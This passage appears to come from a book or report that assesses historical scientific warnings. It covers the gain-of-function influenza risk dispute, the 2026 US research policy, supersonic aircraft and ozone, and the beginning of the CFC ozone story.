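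This first dispute was mostly about deliberate misuse, which Asilomar had left off its agenda, but some critics were already more worried about accidents. *A Plea for Caution* (2012) describes a pandemic that begins with an accidental release. Such releases had happened before, and each new laboratory working with the virus would make another release more likely. Nobody knew whether the altered virus could spread among people, but the experiments were meant to mimic adaptation to humans.

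Two years later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, disclosed several accidents in its own laboratories. Staff had sent out anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and a flu sample without knowing that it contained a highly pathogenic bird flu virus. Later in 2014 they made a similar mistake with Ebola virus. Nobody is known to have been infected, but the accidents happened in some of the best-equipped laboratories in the world.

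On 14 July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, warned in a statement that accidents with newly created pathogens would raise "grave new concerns" (quoted in ZNetwork's *An Accident Waiting to Happen*). RT Magazine's *Scientists Call for Limit on Creating Dangerous Pathogens* reports that the group wanted researchers to curtail experiments creating such pathogens until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks and benefits, and called for a process like Asilomar.

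That October the American government stopped new funding for projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 18 of the NIH's more than 250 active projects on these viruses. It ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted a review framework. Before the department funded any proposal likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, a panel would examine whether the benefits justified the risks. The framework set no numerical limit on the risk.

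### A path with support for nearly every link

The path to harm in this warning has few steps. A laboratory worker catches the altered virus, perhaps without noticing, and infects somebody outside the laboratory. The virus then spreads faster than health authorities can contain it, and some fraction of those infected die.

Most of these steps have happened separately. Workers have caught viruses in high-containment laboratories in China, Singapore, Taiwan, Russia and the United Kingdom. In Beijing in 2004, infected laboratory workers passed SARS on to others, and one worker's mother died. As for the last step, no one has ever stopped a readily transmissible influenza virus from going round the world once it was widespread. The least certain step is whether a virus that spreads among ferrets would also spread among people, since nobody can run that experiment. Ferrets are a good enough guide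 to put the warning at about Level 3, though a strict grader might keep it at Level 2 because of that one step.

Fouchier accepted this path. In his published defence of the research, he traced an infection from the worker to the outside world, as his critics had, and gave each step a probability. Bernard Davis had argued in 1974 that recombinant bacteria would not spread at all, whereas Fouchier argued only that each step was very unlikely in his laboratory.

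### Two thousand deaths a year, or one escape in 33 billion years

Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, and Inglesby, of a health security centre in Baltimore, began with accident reports from American laboratories handling "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government regulates most closely. These laboratories had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in about 2,044 laboratory-years. That is roughly 0.2% per laboratory per year. They also used records from the NIH's infectious disease institute, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year.

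They then needed the chance that one infection would lead to uncontrolled spread. A computer simulation had put it at 10% to 20%, and simpler models at 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by 5% to 60% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

For the death toll, they assumed that 24% to 38% of the world's 7 billion people would catch the virus, as in past pandemics, and that 1% to 60% of those infected would die. These inputs imply 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article gives 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not follow from its inputs.) Multiplying the implied range by the chance of a pandemic gives an expected toll of roughly 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. This is an average over many laboratory-years, nearly all with no deaths and a very few with a great many.

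In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier estimated the risk from the same accident reports and adjusted it for the precautions in Rotterdam. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so he put the risk at less than one in 70,000 per person per year. He assumed that airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs would reduce it at least tenfold. Vaccination would prevent 65% of the remaining infections, and prompt antiviral treatment would prevent 80% of those left. This gives one infection per ten million worker-years, or one per million years in a laboratory with ten workers.

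He then divided the 5% to 60% chance of spread by 100 because vaccinated and treated workers would give off less virus. He divided it by 100 again because quarantine would limit an infected worker to at most one contact, instead of an adult's usual hundred or so. Finally, he halved it because the virus was adapted to ferrets. Overall, he estimated that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once every 33 billion years, and noted that the Earth is about 5 billion years old.

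| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker is infected, per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | under 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| The infection spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Both, per laboratory-year | 0.01% to 0.1% | under 1 in 33 billion | about 40 million |
| Share of the world infected | 24% to 38% | lower, no figure | – |
| Share of the infected who die | 1% to 60% | lower, no figure | – |

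The chance that an infection spreads contributes most to the gap, and nearly all of the difference in that chance comes from the two divisions by 100. Using the NIH institute's worker-hours instead of the accident reports widens the gap in the chance of infection to a factor of about 100,000, which is larger than the gap in the chance of spread. The assumed death toll does not contribute to the overall gap on either measure. Fouchier called that toll unrealistic but did not give a figure of his own.

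### Are the precautions independent?

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected to almost every one of these adjustments. They called the tenfold reduction for better equipment arbitrary. They estimated from clinical studies that vaccines and antivirals together would make an infected worker perhaps five to eight times less infectious, not a hundred times. They also accused Fouchier of counting some protections twice, since many of the workers in the accident reports had also been vaccinated and treated.

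They also had a statistical objection to how Fouchier used the absence of viral infections. When an event has not happened in some number of years, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is three divided by that number, not one divided by it. For 2,044 laboratory-years without a viral infection, that limit is about 0.15%, not far below the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace. Even 0.15% is favorable to his case, because many of those laboratory-years came from laboratories that did not work on viruses or had a different level of containment.

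They also raise, in pieces, a more basic difficulty. Fouchier multiplies the effects of the precautions as if they were independent, but several of them depend on somebody noticing the accident. A worker who doesn't know about an exposure won't take antivirals or go into quarantine. If just one infection in ten goes unnoticed, quarantine reduces the spread about ninefold rather than a hundredfold, however strict it is. In most past laboratory infections nobody could identify a direct cause, so one in ten may well be too low.

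The CDC accidents bypassed almost all the precautions at once. Staff sent the material to other laboratories believing it was safe, and nobody there would have had the cabinets or the vaccine. Any estimate as low as one in 33 billion depends on such mistakes being impossible, yet they had happened three times in one year.

Fouchier replied that the CDC accidents had infected nobody and that he did not see how they affected his calculation. But in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”* (2015), he conceded that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some of the bird flu viruses under study, and that no biosafety measure could stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the lab.

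The critics' figures also had weaknesses, several of which they listed themselves. Most of this research took place in laboratories with better containment than the average laboratory in the accident reports. The altered virus might kill fewer than 1% of those infected, or might not spread among people at all. Fouchier also made a fair point about scale, counting "just over a handful" of laboratories doing work of this type. If there were six, the critics' own figures imply an added risk of between 0.06% and 0.6% a year. Natural influenza pandemics had occurred about every 30 years, a much higher risk of roughly 3% a year. This suggests the research would not be the main cause of pandemics, but people might still not want to add to the risk.

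Fouchier said that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the experiments were meant to show which changes would make bird flu dangerous to people, and that Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". If only one altered strain in four were dangerous to humans, the risk of an accident would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, which hardly matters when the estimate spans a factor of hundreds. But health officials who used the results to decide which wild viruses to worry about would be wrong three times out of four. Doubt about the ferrets therefore weakens the case for the research more than the case against it. Fouchier answered that animal models can teach scientists the fundamentals of transmission even if they must check the results before applying them to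 people. That is reasonable, but it is a more modest benefit than early warning of a pandemic.

### The government's own estimate

The pause was meant to allow time for a neutral party to estimate the risk, and the NIH hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to do it. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the chance of an accident in American research of this type causing a pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1% a year. Gryphon's highest estimate for all such American research equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's figure for a single laboratory, so Gryphon saw a lower risk than they did. But even its lowest estimate is more than half a million times Fouchier's figure for Rotterdam, a gap far too large to explain by the number of laboratories.

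Gryphon also judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk from accidents. This is probably its least well supported conclusion, because there is nothing like accident records from which to estimate some rate of deliberate misuse. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, notes that estimates of misuse have to allow for the unpredictable actions of people who may wish to do harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* doubles Gryphon's figures to include misuse, then multiplies by four on the assumption that a quarter of the research is American. The result is a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

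A 50-fold range is much narrower than a 40-million-fold one, but it may still be too wide to base a decision on. Gryphon suggested that a laboratory outbreak of an unaltered influenza virus could kill between 4 million and 80 million people. If an altered virus did similar damage, the expected toll from American research would be between 80 and 80,000 deaths a year. A modest improvement in vaccines or surveillance could justify the research if the toll were 80, but it is hard to think of a benefit that would justify 80,000.

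Neither Fouchier nor his critics put a number on the benefits. CDC scientists said they had used findings from the ferret studies to send teams to Cambodia and to judge the threat from another bird flu virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that nobody knew whether those decisions were good, because no one had ever identified a pandemic strain before its pandemic. They also thought it was critical to compare the experiments with other uses of the same money. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, had similarly argued that researchers may put lives at risk only if the benefits are large enough and no safer method could provide them. Under that rule, the experiments could be unjustified even at the low end of Gryphon's range if safer work could provide the same benefits.

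### What the accident records can show

Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases of select agents. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* notes that eleven of these involved infections, and that none of the infected workers died or infected anybody else. This is good evidence that careful workers still get infected and that most of them do not infect others. But most of the pathogens in those laboratories do not spread between people the way influenza does, so we can infer little from these cases about how an altered flu virus would spread.

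The records also have gaps. Laboratories in many countries under-report infections, and few routinely test their workers' blood for signs of infection. The American figures also did not separate the hours worked at different levels of containment, so no one can calculate an accurate rate from them.

Fouchier mentions that a decade of transmission studies had produced no recorded infections. Six laboratories working for ten years would amount to 60 laboratory-years. Under the rule his critics used, zero infections in that time is compatible with any rate up to 5% per laboratory per year, which is 25 times their estimate, so the record was too short to show which side was right.

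The most troubling episode in the history of influenza research came decades earlier. H1N1 influenza disappeared from humans in 1957, then reappeared in China and the Soviet Union in 1977 and spread around the world, mostly infecting people too young to have been exposed to it before. Flu viruses change constantly as they circulate, but this one was nearly identical to strains from about 1950, so it had presumably been stored in a freezer for most of the intervening years.

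One explanation is that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Another is that scientists gave it to people in a trial of a live vaccine that they had not weakened enough. A third, which has had less support, is that it survived in natural ice. Fouchier says that we do not know what happened. He points out that researchers at the time worked with little containment and tested both weakened and ordinary strains on volunteers, and concludes that the episode cannot show that a virus escaped from a modern high-containment laboratory.

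That is correct, but if either of the first two explanations is right, human activity has started one worldwide influenza epidemic, and the last steps of the path have already happened. The virus was an old natural strain, however, so 1977 is evidence about the danger of releasing a flu virus to which many people have no immunity. It does not show that altering viruses makes such an epidemic more likely.

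### COVID-19 as a test of the warning

Many people regard the COVID-19 pandemic as the event that critics of this research had predicted. Official assessments differ on its origin. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization reported that the weight of the available evidence suggested a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not exclude a laboratory accident, because China had not provided the information the group had requested.

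American intelligence agencies have disagreed about the virus's origin. In an assessment published in June 2023, five leaned towards natural exposure, the FBI and the Department of Energy leaned towards a laboratory, and almost all judged that the virus was not genetically engineered. The Central Intelligence Agency had no view then, but in January 2025 it said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely.

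A natural origin would not refute the warning. Both sides accepted that nature causes pandemics, and even Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated only a 0.6% to 6% chance that six laboratories working for ten years would cause one. On their figures, the most likely outcome was that these laboratories would not cause a pandemic.

A laboratory origin would support the warning, but how strongly would depend on what the laboratory had been doing. If a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting samples from bats or growing the virus in a dish, that would confirm that a pandemic can start with an infected researcher. It would be a strong argument for better biosafety, but it would not show that gain-of-function experiments were to blame. Only an accident with a virus that somebody had altered would fully vindicate the warning.

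Arguments about the origin can also become circular. The evidence is incomplete, so people fill the gaps with what they already believe about how often laboratories have accidents. Someone who thinks accidents are common will find a laboratory origin more plausible, and should not count that conclusion as further evidence that accidents are common. Until there is better evidence, the verdict on the warning has to be "open".

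### A ban without a number

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and told officials to write a new policy. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the suspension stopped 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The new policy took more than 14 months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces a 2024 policy that had absorbed the 2017 framework. It bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Research meets the definition if it has a substantial risk of producing at least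 one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment or bringing back an extinct agent, and is also capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences".

The 2014 pause applied to three kinds of virus, whereas the new policy applies to any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or equipment. If a project could meet the definition, a single independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences money for up to five years.

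The 90-day deadline for setting up the review body passed on 18 October 2026, and the 120-day deadline for agencies to issue guidance passed on 17 November. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to create their own review committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies issue their guidance and the review system exists. The policy does not yet bind privately funded laboratories that take no federal money, though the administration is considering further rules and says a complete ban would need legislation. The NIH is also rewriting its general biosafety rules, and the draft it released for comment in August (NIH 2026) would replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that followed Asilomar.

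ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the health department's preparedness office, calls the result "a single, clear standard". Many scientists disagree. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation think the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow. Lipsitch, one of those supporters, told reporters that the policy could prove either too permissive or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought it would discourage all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and would have preferred investment in safer facilities and training.

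Under the policy, research has "the potential" to cause an outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". Fouchier could conclude from this wording that his work was permissible, while Lipsitch could conclude the opposite. A reviewer still has to decide how often infections go unnoticed and how well a ferret stands in for a person, the same questions they disagreed on in 2015.

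Knowing the path helped laboratories choose precautions that make sense at almost any level of risk, such as using airtight cabinets, vaccinating workers and planning for quarantine. Deciding whether to do the experiments at all is harder, because it depends on how often the precautions fail and on what the experiments are worth. A more detailed account of how a worker might start a pandemic would not have settled either question, but better records of laboratory accidents would have helped both sides with the first. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) argued for that kind of research in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, after their firm, Gryphon, had finished its assessment.

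## Supersonic aircraft and the ozone layer, 1970 to 1978: a warning about a fleet that was never built

In the 1970s, chemists calculated that a large fleet of American supersonic transports (SSTs) would thin the ozone layer, then that it would thicken the layer slightly, and then that it would thin it after all. They were unsure even of the direction of the effect, whereas Fouchier and his critics agreed on the direction of a risk and disagreed about its size. The SSTs would have carried passengers faster than sound at an altitude of about 20 km. Congress stopped funding them in 1971, before either prototype had flown, so nobody could check the calculations against a real fleet.

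### Making and destroying ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. It is toxic near the ground, but most of it is in the stratosphere, about 15 to 50 km up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light from the sun. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, explains that some of this light breaks the weaker chemical bonds typical of living things, and that life on land could not survive without some shield against it.

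In 1930 the British geophysicist Sydney Chapman proposed that four reactions, now known as the Chapman cycle, control the amount of ozone:

1. Ultraviolet light splits an oxygen molecule into two atoms.
2. Each atom joins another oxygen molecule, making ozone.
3. Light splits an ozone molecule into an oxygen molecule and a free atom. The atom usually joins another oxygen molecule within seconds, so the ozone comes back and the only lasting effect is heat.
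4. Occasionally the free atom hits an ozone molecule instead, and the two turn into ordinary oxygen.

The amount of ozone levels off when the fourth reaction removes it as fast as new ozone forms. Heat from the third reaction makes the stratosphere warmer at the top than at the bottom, which keeps the air from mixing vertically. Exhaust released at 20 km therefore stays in the stratosphere for about two years.

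The fourth reaction is slow, but a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up, can do the same job much faster. Nitric oxide (NO) takes an atom from ozone and becomes nitrogen dioxide (NO₂), which then passes the atom to a free oxygen atom and becomes nitric oxide again:

NO + O₃ → NO₂ + O₂

NO₂ + O → NO + O₂

Together these steps turn one ozone molecule and one free oxygen atom into two oxygen molecules, as Chapman's fourth reaction does, and regenerate the nitric oxide. The nitric oxide can repeat the cycle until it drifts out of the stratosphere or turns into something less reactive, such as nitric acid. A few parts per billion of nitrogen oxides can therefore control the amount of ozone, which is hundreds of times more abundant.

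### From water vapour to nitrogen oxides

Around 1950, Chapman's four reactions seemed to account for the ozone in the atmosphere. Then rockets measured the sun's ultraviolet light directly and chemists remeasured the reactions. By 1966 the theory predicted three to four times too much ozone, so something else had to be destroying it. Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes the search for the missing process in *The Nitrogen Oxides Controversy* (1981).

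Scientists first suspected water, because fragments of water molecules can also act as catalysts. This explanation required two reactions to have certain rates, which nobody had measured. An SST fleet would have added about 10% to the water vapour in the stratosphere, and in 1970 Halstead Harrison, a scientist at Boeing's own research laboratory, calculated that this would destroy 3.8% of the ozone. Despite the precise figure, his warning was at Level 2, a possible causal path. In 1971 a laboratory reported that one of the two reactions was at least 5,000 times too slow, which seemed to rule out the explanation. The report was badly wrong, but later experiments still put both rates at only about a tenth of what the explanation needed.

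The second suspected cause of ozone loss was nitrogen oxides. Crutzen (1970), in *The influence of nitrogen oxides on the atmospheric ozone content*, calculated that they were the main destroyers of natural ozone between about 25 and 40 km. The evidence was indirect. Other researchers had detected nitric acid, which forms from nitrogen oxides, in the stratosphere. Crutzen called for urgent measurements of the oxides themselves and did not mention aircraft.

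Aircraft engines make nitrogen oxides because they heat air, which is mostly nitrogen and oxygen. In the summer of 1970, a study group sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimated how much an SST fleet would add and concluded that the amount "may be neglected". At a government meeting in Boulder, Colorado, in March 1971, two scientists presented a calculated ozone loss of 1.8%. Johnston noticed that they had used a rate 10,000 times too high for a reaction that helps make ozone. With the correct rate, and the new low rate for water, the loss came to 49%. Johnston moved that the panel recommend treating nitrogen oxides as potentially important, but the panel voted the motion down.

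### A quarter of the ozone, or half

That June, Johnston (1971) set out the full case in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*. He assumed that 500 aircraft would each cruise at 20 km for seven hours a day, and that their exhaust would accumulate for two years. The engine makers expected the exhaust to contain 1,000 parts per million of nitric oxide. Johnston lowered this to 350 because the commercial jets of the day emitted much less than that. After finishing the report, he heard estimates from 50 to 1,600.

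Nobody could calculate how far the exhaust would spread vertically, so Johnston ran his calculations for six assumed depths. In a typical set of results, exhaust confined to a band one kilometre deep reduced the world's ozone by 3%, and exhaust spread through deeper bands reduced it by 12% to 23%. Under busy routes, where there might be ten times as much exhaust, the loss reached about half. The report's conclusions begin with a reduction of "about a factor of two", which matches the results for busy routes, not the worldwide ones.

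Johnston acknowledged that these figures could be wrong if nitrogen oxides turned into nitric acid faster than expected, if the engines were cleaner, or if there were reactions nobody had thought of. But he was confident that added nitrogen oxides would reduce ozone everywhere in the stratosphere, so winds could only move the damage from one place to another.

The link to human health came mostly from people other than Johnston. He said the subject was outside his competence, and cited research on snow blindness in rabbits and on plants that died under ultraviolet light, but nothing on skin cancer. According to Schummer, people first worried that damage to the ozone layer would affect the climate, and became more alarmed when physiologists pointed out that it could also cause skin cancer. In the middle of the decade, Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* reported that an MIT model predicted a 16%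 loss of ozone in the Northern Hemisphere, and that people would run a much higher risk of blindness and skin cancer.

### Why Congress stopped the aircraft

Congress ended funding for the SST in March 1971, three months before Johnston's report, so the cancellation was not a response to his warning about the ozone layer.

The government had been paying for two prototypes, and the manufacturers were to repay it from the sale of 500 to 800 aircraft. Johnston, Prather and Watson (1991), in *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft*, recall that the debate was mainly about economics, national priorities and the sonic boom, the bang heard on the ground when a supersonic aircraft passes. Ozone came up late, mainly because of water vapour. Concern about ozone may have swayed some votes. But Johnston, who wrote the historical part of the review, had more reason than most people to exaggerate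 the importance of ozone, which makes his account of its small role more credible. Cost and noise seem to have been the main reasons the American fleet was never built.

Johnston's warning helped bring about a research programme. In a short profile of Johnston, Kristen Brida credits his paper and his lobbying with the creation of the Climatic Impact Assessment Program (CIAP). Congress assigned CIAP to the Department of Transportation in autumn 1971 and wanted an answer by the end of 1974.

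CIAP's researchers measured nitrogen oxides in the stratosphere, many of them for the first time, and confirmed Crutzen's hypothesis. They concluded that exhaust from a large fleet would reduce ozone. In one of their model studies, the loss was 12% worldwide and 25% in the worst-affected region. Johnston later restated his own worldwide estimate for the same amount of exhaust as 13%, give or take 10. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because models that share a mistaken reaction rate will all be wrong. CIAP recommended that manufacturers redesign their engines to emit a sixtieth as much nitrogen oxide.

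### One reaction, thirty times faster

Nitrogen oxides also make ozone. In city air, sunlight acting on nitrogen oxides and unburnt fuel produces the ozone in smog, and higher up methane can take the place of the fuel. In 1974 Johnston and a co-worker calculated that adding nitrogen oxides causes a net gain in ozone below about 13 km and a net loss above it. An SST flying at 20 km would have been well above that height.

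Then a laboratory remeasured the reaction between nitric oxide and HO₂, a fragment of water, and found it about 30 times faster than chemists had believed. The faster reaction speeds up the smog reactions, which make ozone. It also produces more of another fragment, OH, which removes nitrogen dioxide from the catalytic cycle by turning it into nitric acid. In the models, the height at which the exhaust makes as much ozone as it destroys rose above 20 km, so much of the exhaust would now make ozone.

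In *An Assessment of the Effect of Supersonic Aircraft Operations on the Stratospheric Ozone Content* (1978), Poppoff, Whitten and colleagues calculated for NASA that 100 advanced SSTs flying at 20 km would increase total ozone by 0.03% to 0.12%. CIAP had estimated a loss of 0.88% for 100 large SSTs. Poppoff's team attributed most of the difference to revised reaction rates, and warned that no conclusive assessment was yet possible. Their small net increase was the difference between a gain at lower altitudes and a loss at higher ones, so a modest error in either could have turned it into a net loss. They also found that with much cleaner engines, water vapour would matter again and might cause a slight net loss.

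Researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California repeatedly calculated how the same hypothetical injection of nitrogen oxides would affect ozone. Through 1981 they modeled air movements the same way, so the changes in their results came from changes in how they modeled chemistry and sunlight.

| When they did the calculation | Change in total ozone |
|---|---|
| 1972 | 33% loss |
| 1975 | 10% loss |
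| 1977 to mid-1980 | gain |
| 1981 | about 5% loss |
| 1988 | a loss about as large as at the end of CIAP |

Before the second reversal, measurements already suggested that the models overestimated OH. The 1979 models predicted far more nitric acid in the stratosphere than balloons and aircraft had found. In 1980 several laboratories, including Johnston's, found that OH reacts with nitric acid and two related compounds much faster than chemists had thought. These reactions use up OH, and with the new rates the model again predicted an ozone loss instead of a gain.

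A solar storm and nuclear tests had meanwhile provided two rough tests of how nitrogen oxides affect ozone. In August 1972 a burst of protons from the sun created nitrogen oxides high over the Arctic, and a satellite measured a sharp fall in ozone between 35 and 50 km. Models using the 1980 rates reproduced the fall fairly well. This is good evidence for the catalytic cycle, but at heights well above those at which an SST would fly. Nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 had put nitrogen oxides into the lower stratosphere, which is closer to what an SST fleet would do. The calculated loss peaked at 4% in 1963, but ozone varies so much naturally in the long record from Arosa, Switzerland, that Johnston could neither detect such a loss nor rule it out.

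### Later fleets, and rockets

Interest in supersonic airliners revived in the late 1980s. Johnston and colleagues report that a commercially viable fleet with the engines of the day, cruising at about 20 km, would reduce global ozone by about 15%. The loss depended heavily on altitude. In one model, the same exhaust caused a 7.6% loss when released between 18 and 21 km but only 0.7% between 15 and 18 km, and a small change in how the model mixed the air changed the second figure 70-fold. In 1981 Johnston had expected a clear answer within ten years. By 1990 he thought no model could yet show where between 14 and 19 km it was safe to fly, and he asked for another two to four years.

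By then manufacturers had listed ozone among the problems they would have to solve before building a supersonic aircraft. The National Research Council's *The Atmospheric Effects of Stratospheric Aircraft Project* (1998) again considered a fleet of 500, which was also never built. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, predicted that nitrogen oxides, water vapour and sulphate from supersonic aircraft would reduce total ozone.

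Rockets already fly through the stratosphere, and their numbers are growing fast. In *The Impact of Rocket-Emitted Chlorine on Stratospheric Ozone*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) modelled the chlorine from solid-fuel rockets, which catalyses ozone destruction as nitrogen oxides do. Ten times the emissions of 2019 would reduce near-global ozone by 0.04%, and 52 times by 0.23%, with larger losses near the poles. One reviewer asked why anybody should expect so many solid-fuel launches. Another asked why the study left out nitrogen oxides, which earlier work had found more important than chlorine. The losses look small, but they are for only one ingredient of the exhaust, and the 0.23% figure, like the supersonic warning, assumes a fleet that does not exist.

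### What verdict is possible?

Johnston's 1971 warning was close to Level 3. Chemists had measured the two catalytic reactions in the laboratory, and the nitric acid in the stratosphere suggested that nitrogen oxides were already active there. But nobody had measured the exhaust of an SST engine at cruise, or knew how quickly nitrogen oxides turned into nitric acid in the stratosphere, so a strict grader would put it at Level 2. CIAP's measurements strengthened the warning. The percentages did not raise it to Level 4, because that requires a model that predicts observations, and the models were still badly wrong about nitric acid in 1979.

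The scale also doesn't account for competing effects. No later measurement disproved the path from exhaust to ozone loss, but scientists revised their estimates of how strongly the same exhaust also produces ozone. Someone could have checked every step in Johnston's chain and still have been wrong about whether the exhaust would decrease or increase ozone overall.

The verdict on the warning has to be "open". It cannot count as vindicated, because no large fleet flew, and "averted" does not fit well, because Congress acted mainly on cost and noise. In 1978 a critic might have called the warning unfounded and cited the latest models as evidence. But the main assessments from 1981 to 1999 supported the conditional claim that 500 supersonic aircraft flying at 20 km would reduce ozone, though the size of the loss depended heavily on the engines and the altitude.

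Concorde, the Anglo-French SST that did enter service, flew too little to test the warning. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere* counts 13 in airline use, each flying about 600 hours a year. Together they flew under 8,000 hours a year, compared with nearly 1.3 million for Johnston's fleet. If the ozone loss shrank in proportion, 13% would become less than 0.1%, which is too small to detect in the Arosa record, since that record could not reveal even a 4% loss.

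Johnston argued in 1981 that nobody had been able to prove the fleet safe or unsafe, but that there had been ample grounds for demanding a study. That seems right, and a government could have asked for cleaner engines without knowing whether the ozone loss would be 3% or 23%. A government deciding in 1978 would have faced a harder choice, because the best calculations then implied that cleaner engines would do nothing for ozone. If the later calculations are right, the 1978 result was a case of negative learning, in which new technical information moves scientific belief away from the truth. The episode lasted about three years, but airliners built to the standards of 1978 would have flown for decades.

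## CFCs and the ozone hole, 1974 to 1987: the right harm by a path nobody predicted

After Johnston's warning about aircraft that nobody built, the next warning about the ozone layer concerned products that people already had at home. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are small molecules of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Because they don't burn or poison anyone, manufacturers used them from the 1930s in refrigerators, in place of fluids such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, and later in most spray cans. Schummer reports that yearly production of the two main ones, CFC-11 and CFC-12, rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974.

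In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in Nature arguing that CFCs would destroy ozone. They were right about the gases and the harm, but the most severe loss appeared over Antarctica in spring, in a part of the stratosphere where their theory predicted hardly any. Official forecasts of ozone loss had been falling for years by the time anyone reported it.

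### From the spray can to the stratosphere

The work began with a measurement by James Lovelock, an independent British scientist who had built a detector that could find CFCs at a few parts per trillion. A funding panel rejected his plan to use it at sea because its members thought such a measurement impossible. Lovelock sailed towards Antarctica anyway in 1971 and found CFC-11 in every air sample. He saw no danger in the gas and wanted to use it to trace how air moves between the hemispheres.

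Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls being struck that the amount in the air roughly equalled all the CFC-11 that anyone had ever made. He wanted to know what would eventually happen to it. Molina, who had just joined his laboratory, chose the problem from a list. Neither had much experience of atmospheric chemistry. Their argument had four steps:

1. CFCs accumulate in the lower atmosphere. Most gases leave it in one of three ways: sunlight breaks up coloured ones, rain washes out soluble ones, and OH, the reactive fragment of water, attacks those that contain hydrogen. CFCs are colourless, barely dissolve in water and contain no hydrogen.
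2. They drift upwards, very slowly. Molina and Rowland calculated that a molecule would last between 40 and 150 years. If emissions stayed constant, the amount in the air would climb for decades, to between 10 and 30 times the level of the early 1970s.
3. Above about 25 km they meet ultraviolet light that the ozone layer keeps from the air below. It breaks off a chlorine atom: CCl₂F₂ + UV → CClF₂ + Cl.
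4. The chlorine destroys ozone catalytically, as nitric oxide does: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂, then ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine atom is then free to start again.

Sometimes the chlorine reacts with methane instead and forms hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone, but OH can free the chlorine again. Rowland estimated that one chlorine atom removes about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere for good.

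In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland compared CFCs with the supersonic fleet and gave no percentage for the ozone loss. An earlier estimate gave the number of nitric oxide molecules that aircraft would need to emit to destroy 6% of the ozone. CFC emissions at the 1972 rate would eventually release the same number of chlorine atoms in the stratosphere. The slow step of the chlorine cycle was also about six times faster than the slow step of the nitrogen one. Molina and Rowland warned that, because CFCs take so long to rise, any damage would go on growing for some time after people stopped releasing them.

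### What they had measured and what they had calculated

Much of this chain had been published before Molina and Rowland put it together. Lovelock's survey supported the first step. Chemists had measured which wavelengths CFCs absorb, which supported the third step, and Molina and Rowland extended those measurements. Other laboratories had published rates for the reactions in the fourth step, and Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had described the chlorine cycle in 1973 while studying volcanoes and the exhaust of the planned space shuttle. Stolarski and Cicerone knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere, and Molina and Rowland then identified CFCs as one.

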